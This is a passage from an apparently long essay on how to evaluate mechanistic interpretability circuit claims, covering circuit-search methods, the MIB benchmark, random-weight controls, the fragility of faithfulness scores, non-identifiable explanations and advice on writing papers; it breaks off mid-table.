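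ACDC failed to recover the Negative Name Movers, which human researchers had found, when it optimised the logit difference, presumably because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score improves that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also compared the algorithms without a reference circuit, by plotting KL divergence against circuit size on another task, and ACDC had a slight lead for circuits of more than 20 edges. After acceptance, they fixed a bug in one of the baseline results, so the reviewers had judged part of the comparison on incorrect results.

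NeurIPS accepted the ACDC paper as a spotlight. Its reviews would not open on OpenReview, and neither would those of the benchmark that ICML accepted two years later, so it is unclear whether reviewers were more impressed by ACDC's results or by finally having something to compare. In their class notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) see ACDC's value more in its framing than in its algorithm.

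The algorithm was certainly overtaken quickly. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, beat it and the other existing methods within the year, using an approximation:

$$\text{effect of an edge} \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the value the edge carries, on the corrupted or the clean prompt, and the last term is the slope of the metric $F$ with respect to $a$. If the slope is 0.4 and the two values differ by 3, the estimated effect is 1.2. One backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives the slopes for all edges at once. The whole search takes one backward pass and two ordinary runs of the model, whereas ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. However, the estimate assumes that $F$ changes linearly with $a$. If the real effect levels off at 0.5,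 the estimate of 1.2 is more than twice the correct value.

These estimates also treat each edge separately, which can be a problem in a model with backup heads. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* instead describes a method that learns a mask over all the edges together. On a version of IOI with many templates, its circuit had 2.65 times fewer edges than one from earlier methods. The method also recovered the circuits in small transformers compiled from a known program, which are a better check than human opinion, though very artificial. In Code Llama 13B, it found two circuits that matched the full model with more than 99.96% of the edges removed.

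### A shared test for search methods

Each of these papers used its own tasks and metrics, and authors could hardly help favouring the ones that suited their method. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, ICML 2025), fixed both in advance. Its circuit track uses two widely studied tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, along with two kinds of multiple-choice question that few people had studied. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the benchmark includes a model on a task only if it gets at least 75% right. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that aren't in the public data.

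Mueller and colleagues noticed that people meant two different things by a good circuit. Some wanted the part of the model that makes it do the task well, and others wanted a part that behaves just like the model, mistakes included. MIB therefore has two scores. Both start from faithfulness $f$, scaled so that the full model gets 1 and an empty circuit gets 0, and add it up over circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model:

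$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR and a low CMD are both good. Circuits that copy the model exactly at every size get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Circuits that prefer the right answer twice as strongly as the model does get a better CPR, 2, but a CMD of 1, the same as circuits that do nothing.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on MIB in which three teams submitted eight methods in total to the circuit track. Some of the methods' CMD scores are below.

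| Search method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Simple multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, with slopes averaged over several inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
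| The same, with slopes averaged over several activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Every method easily beats a random circuit, but a reviewer's request to "compare with the best method" is unclear unless it names the task, because a method's performance varies between tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the three methods that use corrupted prompts tie near the best possible score, and the choice of patched-in values affects the score far more than the choice of algorithm. Averaging the slopes, which is meant to correct for the straight-line assumption, helps a lot on IOI in Qwen but hurts on the science questions. In the competition, one team's method scored 0.01 on IOI in Qwen and 0.45 on simple multiple choice in Llama.

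MIB also contains a small model that its developers trained to have a known circuit. On this model, methods are scored on how well they rank true edges above false ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Attribution patching with average values scored 0.78 and the corrupted-prompt version scored 0.73, the reverse of their order in the table. This is only one artificial model, but it is the only one in the track whose true circuit is known.

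The MIB benchmark has made search methods easier to compare. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reuses the scores that the MIB paper reports for other methods on Llama 3.1. Its own method ranks first by CMD on three of five tasks and second on the other two. The leaderboard is still open, and *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) reports that its method, MAttr, was at the top with an average score of 5.6.

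This must be a CPR score, since a low CMD is better, and it is a strange one. If the average CPR is 5.6, the average CMD over the same circuits has to be at least 4.6, several times worse than for a random circuit. The winning circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the models they come from. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, attributes most of MAttr's higher CPR to this kind of overshoot. It compares the two over twelve pairs of model and task, using circuits made of whole heads and MLPs instead of edges. Its figures work out at an average CMD of 0.24 for its own method and 0.92 for MAttr. A rival has every reason to prefer the metric on which it wins, but for a paper that wants to explain what a model does, CMD is plainly the more relevant of the two. (The next section takes up how easily faithfulness scores shift.)

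MIB's second track, on finding where a model represents a given variable, includes a comparison with a simpler technique. Sparse autoencoders split activations into more readable features, but training them takes considerable compute. Mueller and colleagues found that, with one exception, these features were no better than the model's own neurons, which need no extra training, for locating variables such as the carried 1 in a sum. Reviewers are likely to ask authors who build an explanation out of such features how plain neurons compare.

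For a case study, though, MIB has a more basic limit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind test where a circuit is, not what its parts do, and proposes the first benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits. If Wang and colleagues had entered their 26 heads in MIB, it would have scored the list of heads but not the three-step algorithm.

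### Would the method find something in noise?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In its own small demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews, and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones to some extent.

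The most thorough example concerns automatic interpretability scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a large language model describe when each one was active. The language model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active. Correct judgements are supposed to show that the description is good and the feature interpretable.

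In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but this does not prove that the features are imaginary. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so some features respond to a single word, and a feature that is active on "Tuesday" is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect: features in later layers responded to a wider range of words only in the trained models, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the smallest Pythia models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones, as they had in an earlier study of one-layer transformers. A check that passes on a toy model may therefore fail on a large one.

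Circuit searches can also find circuits where none exist. Conmy and colleagues tested their method and two pruning baselines on networks with reset weights. Reassuringly, all the methods did much better on trained networks. But both pruning baselines also had some success on the reset ones, which Conmy and colleagues took as a sign that those methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

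A more recent test kept the trained network but made the task nonsensical. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes models whose weights are mostly zeros and a pruning method for extracting circuits from them. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an informal replication, applies that method to the task of saying "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to look like a discovery. One commenter on the replication suggested that if a search can switch off any combination of nodes in a big network, it can pick ones whose effects cancel in just the way the task requires.

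Researchers who haven't trained or scrambled anything can still compare their circuit with random circuits of the same size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, does this automatically and reports

$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{\sigma_{\text{rand}}},$$

the circuit's score minus the average random score, divided by the spread of the random scores. The random average has to be measured, because it isn't always zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so a circuit scoring 0.25 there would have little to boast of.

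Beating random circuits is usually too easy. If the invented twelve-head circuit has a logit difference of 2.7, and random sets of twelve heads average 0.1 with a spread of 0.2, then $z$ is 13, which looks overwhelming. But more than three-quarters of random twelve-head sets from GPT-2 small's 144 heads contain none of the three Name Movers, so they had almost no chance of scoring well. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. The two that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal of a circuit that preserves the behaviour, is necessary for it and has no spare edges. The four discovered in trained transformers fell short of that ideal but were still far better than random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise calls its randomised-network test a low bar.

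### What a paper about one behaviour owes its reviewers

It isn't fair to require a case study to beat ACDC or the current leader on MIB if it doesn't claim a better way of searching for circuits. Attribution patching now takes so little compute that authors might as well run it and report any important component that their own analysis missed. But automated methods often disagree with each other, as Li and Subramani found, so disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that a circuit found by hand is wrong.

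Reviewers can fairly require every circuit analysis to include a random control of the same size. Authors can easily add one in a rebuttal, and they can make it a harder test than *CircuitKIT* does by choosing the comparison sets more carefully. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, is a good example. Removing the 20 top-ranked parts of its circuit cut GPT-2's faithfulness to 0.014. Removing the most damaging comparison set, chosen from sets that were sampled or taken from further down the ranking, left faithfulness above 0.7. The study also repeated the search from three random seeds with different data, and the resulting circuits shared at least 80% of their edges.

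Whether to demand an untrained network depends on how the authors found their circuit. If they learned a mask or used sparse autoencoders, the examples above are reason enough. For a hand analysis like the IOI paper's it would add little, since an untrained GPT-2 small has no consistent preference for Anna over Tom and there would be nothing to explain. Wang and colleagues already had a more useful control in their copying test, which compared the Name Movers with an average head. As for simpler techniques, a reviewer can reasonably ask for them when the abstract promises something practical, such as catching a model's errors, and otherwise not. (More papers have begun to make such promises, as a later section describes.)

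None of this tests the explanation itself, which is best compared with another explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing findings against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes, and random weights are only the crudest of these. For IOI, one alternative is that the model avoids whichever name occurs most often, but Nainani and colleagues found evidence against this using reworded prompts. Reviewers seldom get much help in thinking of an alternative explanation, which takes some knowledge of the task, but a rival search method or a random circuit can't replace one. Chughtai and colleagues could have made both of those comparisons on their permutation networks and passed, because their dispute with Stander and colleagues was about what the neurons were computing and hardly at all about which neurons mattered.

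## Which numbers show that a circuit explanation is right?

The two groups who disagreed about permutation networks both had excellent numbers. A reviewer who can't check an explanation against a known answer will still want a number, usually a faithfulness score. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems in statistics, researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

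Reviewer jy1a's objection to averages in the IOI reviews is still the best-documented criticism of a metric by a reviewer. Since then, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have each accepted a paper that questions the evidence for circuits much more broadly, so reviewers can now cite published reasons for distrusting a percentage.

### 93.7% of what?

The usual calculation sets a floor and a ceiling and reports how far the circuit gets from one to the other:

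$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the floor is often random guessing, and the ceiling is the full model. With Chan's hypothetical losses of 10 for random guessing, 2.1 for the model and 2.6 for the circuit, the share is (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1), or 93.7%.

As Chan warned, a far smaller model might also reach a loss of 2.6. The percentage doesn't show this because it is measured against random guessing, and even a model that has learned little more than which words are common does much better than that. If the researchers used the small model's loss as the baseline, the same circuit would score (2.6 − 2.6) / (2.6 − 2.1), which is 0%. Both baselines are valid. The first shows that the circuit does far better than random guessing, and the second shows that it accounts for none of the full model's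 improvement over the small one.

Loss is also a logarithm. When it rises from 2.1 to 2.6, the typical probability of the right word drops from about 12% to 7%, which few people would call a 6% drop in performance. Authors can mostly fix this by printing the three losses next to the percentage. If a family of models of different sizes exists, they can also report which size reaches the circuit's loss.

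For IOI, the floor is a logit difference of 0, so the score is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. This ratio can exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes faithfulness as a measure of the proportion of the model's behaviour that a circuit explains, but its scores include 3.48 for a circuit in the smallest Pythia model and 0.07 for one in Gemma. Since a circuit can't explain 348% of a behaviour, the score of 3.48 only means that the Pythia circuit had a much larger logit difference than the full model.

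Statisticians have a better-behaved measure, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* suggests adapting it to circuits. $R^2$, the share of variance explained, would compare circuit and model prompt by prompt:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (m_i - c_i)^2}{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

where $m_i$ and $c_i$ are the model's and the circuit's logit differences on prompt $i$, and $\bar m$ is the model's average. Take the invented circuit from the discussion of jy1a's objection, which matched the model's average exactly but was badly wrong on all four prompts. Its squared errors add up to 66, while the model's own values vary around their average by only 5, so $R^2$ is 1 − 66/5 = −12.2. A "circuit" that always gave the model's average would get 0. The same circuit thus has a perfect faithfulness score and a dreadful $R^2$. Chan's defence of averages would apply here too, since some of the variation that $R^2$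 counts may be noise that nobody needs to explain.

### One circuit, scores from below 0% to above 100%

Wang and colleagues gave their IOI circuit a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation test, such as what to ablate and what to replace it with. They found that no two of seven earlier papers made all six the same way. They then retested the same IOI circuit, varying several of these choices, details of the prompts and how the score was calculated.

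| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Replace activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average | lower |
| Ignore word positions and treat a head as in or out everywhere | lower |
| Use prompts in which the wrong name comes first | higher |
| Average over more replacement sentences | higher |
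| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so a test that ablates all other connections at those positions fits their hypothesis best. The median score in that test was well over 100%.

The last row of the table can matter a lot, as two invented prompts show. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The averages are 2.05 and 1.75, so the circuit recovers 85%. Calculated separately, the percentages are 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Dividing by a number close to zero produces very large percentages, and Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied a lot from one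 prompt to the next. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences. jy1a had told the authors nearly the same thing two years earlier.

No rule of thumb can correct for these choices. Testing single connections raised the score on IOI, but Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the opposite when they compared similar options on a word-copying task in Pythia models. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of its components than when they kept only the connections the search had selected.

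Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different replacements test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a string, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero makes the output wrong, so by this test it belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with its value on another string changes nothing, because positions are the same in every string, so by this test it can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit from the first test as the correct answer when scoring search methods that rely on the second kind of replacement. When the same kind of replacement was used for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

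The same reasoning applies to "Mary" and "Mary rather than John". Miller and colleagues recommend setting activations to zero if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and using averages if it should only choose between names. They found a starker case in a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was 0%, because those activations supplied the wrong sport. With averages it did dramatically better. (The researchers who proposed the circuit had only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% doesn't refute them.)

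That defence covers the choice of replacement, but hardly the number of sentences in the average or the order of two arithmetic steps, because changing those doesn't change the claim about the model. If a score depends on them, authors should show how much.

### Pass or fail

A percentage also comes with no indication of how high is high enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, the NeurIPS 2024 paper that found published circuits far better than random ones, Shi and colleagues replaced the percentage with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

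- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is as likely to do better than the model as to do worse. The tolerance was 10 percentage points, so anything from 40% to 60% passes.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit matters more than edges added at random. To get a standard of comparison, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new edges and measured the change.

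| Circuit | How often it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled from known programs | identical to the model | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
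| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main text and an appendix conflict. The main text describes that circuit as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges stood out from random ones.

The IOI and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits did better, but they come from toy transformers with two and four layers. Neither GPT-2 circuit was minimal, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

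The equivalence test is less informative than its name suggests, because it counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that was always worse than the model by a tiny amount would fail. The invented circuit with an $R^2$ of −12.2 would pass, because it is too high on half of its prompts and too low on the other half. Circuits also pass the equivalence and independence tests when the researchers fail to detect a difference, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

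They also designed two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones and let the researcher choose how demanding the comparison is. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But when activations from corrupted prompts were used as replacements, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead, so they advise against judging a circuit by that damage alone. They also warn of p-hacking, in which researchers try versions of a test until one gives the result they want. When that happens, a reviewer learns little more from "passes at the 5% level" alone than from "87%" alone.

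### Two ways to build a logic gate

Even if a circuit matched the model perfectly on every input, under every ablation, there could still be several explanations of what it does. Statisticians would say the explanation is not identifiable.

XOR is a logic gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to build it from simpler gates:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$
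$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ OR $b$ | $a$ AND $b$ | $a$ AND NOT $b$ | $b$ AND NOT $a$ | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No test of the outputs can tell the two recipes apart. They use different intermediate steps, but looking inside the network may not settle which one it uses, because neurons don't output clean zeros and ones. A neuron might have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A researcher who counts everything above 0.3 as "on" will call it an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will call it an AND gate. Both labels are accurate, and either can be part of a complete account if the labels on the later neurons are consistent with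 it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network trained to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could test every possible circuit. When run alone, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicts, a much stricter requirement than faithfulness. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

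In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one interpretation. These counts are inflated in a sense, because the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a different explanation, and presumably so do two circuits that differ by one idle connection. But the counting method doesn't matter if two different algorithms both pass the causal test.

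The implications for language models are less clear. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more to do, but they also have far more neurons. The researchers also found 3,209 perfect circuits in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but they counted only circuits in its last few layers, which were almost as small as the XOR network. The permutation networks are more worrying because two groups of researchers reached incompatible explanations without setting out to show that this could happen.

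Méloux and colleagues also give the best reply to their own result, which is that an explanation may not need to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. If a circuit explanation lets people predict or control what a model does, a rival that does so equally well doesn't count against it. This reply works for authors who claim to have a useful description, but those who claim to have found *the* algorithm need some reason to rule out the others, and a perfect faithfulness score isn't one.

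### Would a second analyst find the same circuit?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, an ICML 2026 paper, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when the search is repeated on different prompts. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. They tested IOI and two other standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 80%, perhaps because resampled datasets contain fewer distinct prompts.

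They also kept the prompts fixed and changed the search settings. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so they were equally good by that score. Yet their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 9% to 100%. The IOI circuits in the same model also overlapped poorly, but each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Those circuits explained very little, so the differences between them mean less.

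Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the identifiability problem, which would remain even with unlimited data. More prompts or a better search method might reduce the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 80%.

A high overlap between two networks' circuits can also be misleading evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They listed the ten most heavily used attention heads in an ordinary network and in one where 75% of the weights were zero. The lists overlapped by 67%, but many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which tended to put the same heads on both lists.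 When ties were broken at random, the overlap was 3%.

Other findings in the same study held up. The ranking of training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. They also identified components that one network used for proofs combining several rules but not for the separate rules. Removing these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. So a claim about what a set of components is for can hold even if the list of components depends on the method.

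*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested combinations of seven kinds of analysis choice, including search objective, ablation, metric and size threshold, for IOI in GPT-2 small. Such choices matter because the EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have produced a different one. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every setting from a published implementation. After one search objective crashed, 15,840 analyses remained, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a plain statement about whether the behaviour sits mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is small or spread out.

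| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
| --- | --- |
| All | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

The two most common claims were that the behaviour is spread over early layers (41% of the analyses) and that a small circuit in late layers is responsible (28%). Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

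The 73% is not a fair estimate of how often two sensible researchers would disagree, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000 and a third of them had only 10. The smallest circuits chose the right name about half the time, which is no better than chance, and a reviewer would presumably reject them without a second analyst. Mahale acknowledges that size distorts the overall figure. The 27% isn't quite fair either, because it includes circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which are so large that they all get the same statement. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. These figures all come from one model and one task, though it is the task that circuit researchers have studied most.

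Circuits that look different may do the same thing, as Makou and colleagues found in 75 circuits for the word-copying task. When they changed only how common the words were, the search returned different circuits for rare and common words. But the edges that seemed specific to rare words also helped with common ones, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Their tests detected a difference in small transformers that used two mechanisms, so the negative result is credible.

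Mahale treats this as the strongest objection, checked whether the IOI circuits made the same mistakes, and found that they didn't. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. The two studies don't really conflict, because Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method and let the circuits differ enormously in size. If a circuit changes a little with new prompts, an author can reasonably call the variants equivalent after testing each on the others' prompts. That claim is harder to justify when the circuit changes with the search method.

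### What a reviewer can learn from a high score

Scores are still better than anecdotes. An author can always find a sentence on which a Name Mover attends to the right name, and readers can't tell how many sentences the author looked at first. A score over thousands of sentences is much harder to cherry-pick, and other people can check it. Wang and colleagues had said how they calculated the 87%, so Miller and colleagues could show that it was fragile. Such checks depend on authors stating their assumptions, and the critics largely agree on which ones to state. Miller and colleagues want a precise description of the ablation and of the circuit's intended task, and Sheng and Fu add the selection threshold, the rule for breaking ties and a random baseline.

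If a paper does all this and reports a high score, a reviewer can conclude that the chosen components, plus whatever the ablation leaves in place, are enough to produce most of the model's average performance on those prompts. That is a real finding if the circuit contains only a small share of the model's edges. But other circuits might work too, and this one might fail on some of the prompts.

A high score also doesn't support the explanation of what the components do. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% from a list of heads and positions, not from their account of how the model finds the repeated name and avoids it, so the score would be the same even if that account were completely wrong. Causal scrubbing, which gave 50% or lower, tests the account better, as does the experiment in which reversing two signals also reversed the model's answer.

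Reviewers can ask authors to show how the score varies across prompts, since authors already have the score for each one, and to repeat the test with a second kind of ablation, which is usually possible during the rebuttal. Deriving a prediction from the explanation and testing it takes more work, but a paper with a score of 80% and several successful predictions has a stronger case than one with a score of 95% and no successful predictions.

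## How have authors changed their papers in response?

Wang and colleagues explained one behaviour in GPT-2 small and did only a preliminary analysis of the next larger model. Later authors have often studied more tasks and models. Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks through Pythia models of several sizes, and Li and Subramani ran six tasks on five models. Conmy and colleagues developed ACDC, a method for finding circuits that other people could use.

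These well-known papers aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how much the typical case study has changed. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a recent position paper with references as late as January 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues still complain that much research uses simplified tasks and small models, and that many papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives.

### Reviewers, or cheaper experiments?

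Authors have credited reviewers with only a few specific changes. Chan says the IOI paper explains its task more clearly because of a critical reviewer, and that the review process toned down its claims. Nanda thinks review improved the grokking paper, and Wu and colleagues thank their reviewers for making their paper clearer. Merullo and colleagues wrote about a second task partly to answer critics, who may not have been reviewers.

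Authors also had reasons besides reviews to add models and tasks. By 2026, they could download small models with abilities that had once required Chinchilla, and attribution patching had greatly reduced the compute needed to search for circuits. When testing a second model takes so little work, an author may well do it before a reviewer asks. Researchers who have spent months tracing a circuit by hand also have their own reason to automate the search, because a program would be quicker.

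Conference reviewers may even have discouraged practical applications. Orgad and colleagues argue that conferences accept papers for a novel method alone, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". They don't count such reviews, but they do report the opposite complaint at a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. Actionability was the workshop's theme, so the figure is a poor guide to what reviewers want at the main conference.

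### One to three claims

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda (2025) draws on his experience supervising more than 20 papers. He says a paper should make one to three specific claims, back them with evidence that could rule out other explanations, and give readers a reason to care. Much of the rest can go into appendices, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. Bau Lab's *Week 11*, a writing lesson from computer scientist David Bau's research group, similarly teaches students that reviewers are busy, readers skim, and each paper competes with hundreds of others.

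How much evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. One trustworthy example is enough for an existence proof, which claims only that something happens at least once. Nanda cites the IOI paper, which showed that a model can compensate when researchers remove some of its attention heads. A claim that something happens in general needs evidence from many contexts, and Nanda has never seen a convincing guarantee that something *always* happens in a neural network. Authors can therefore respond to a reviewer who wants more models by testing them or by claiming less. Claiming less takes no extra computing, but Nanda acknowledges that stronger claims usually make papers more interesting.

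He says a good experiment gives clearly different results depending on which hypothesis is true, and he offers a mistake of his own as a warning. For *A Toy Model of Universality*, a study of networks that compose permutations, he worked out the algorithm before he and his co-authors had their key evidence, and he felt very confident when the evidence matched it. Later researchers found that a different explanation was correct. A successful prediction is weaker evidence than it looks if a rival explanation would have predicted the same result.

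Nanda is also wary of results that barely pass a statistical test. The usual threshold is a p-value of 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 5% of the time. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. He suggests a threshold of 0.001 for exploratory work, because researchers could have tested so many hypotheses. A search over thousands of possible circuits is exploratory in this sense.

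He is as strict about baselines as any reviewer. Decent results show only that a technique works, so to show that it is worth using, authors have to compare it with the strongest alternative and put real effort into making that alternative work well. He thinks mechanistic interpretability researchers are especially prone to skipping this step.

He thinks more highly of papers that admit their limitations up front, but doesn't know whether admitting them helps or hurts a paper's chances of acceptance. It would probably have helped the IOI paper, for example, since the limitations section was one of its reviewers' two main concerns.

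Nanda counts negative results, good failed replications and careful replications of shaky results as novel, because they change what a reader should believe. He has the impression that many reviewers disagree, but conferences do accept some of this work. ICML published the paper by Stander and colleagues that contradicted *A Toy Model of Universality*. That paper also presented a new algorithm, though, and one that only reported the contradiction might have done worse.

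### An abstract, sentence by sentence

Nanda's worked example is the abstract of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a paper he co-wrote. A model's activations at any point are a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The paper's main claim is that whether a chat model refuses a request depends on how far this arrow points in one particular direction.

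The table below applies Nanda's general recipe for abstracts to that paper. The entries in the last column are inferences from his comments on the paper, except the final one, which paraphrases the abstract's closing sentence.

| Sentence | Purpose | Content for the refusal paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
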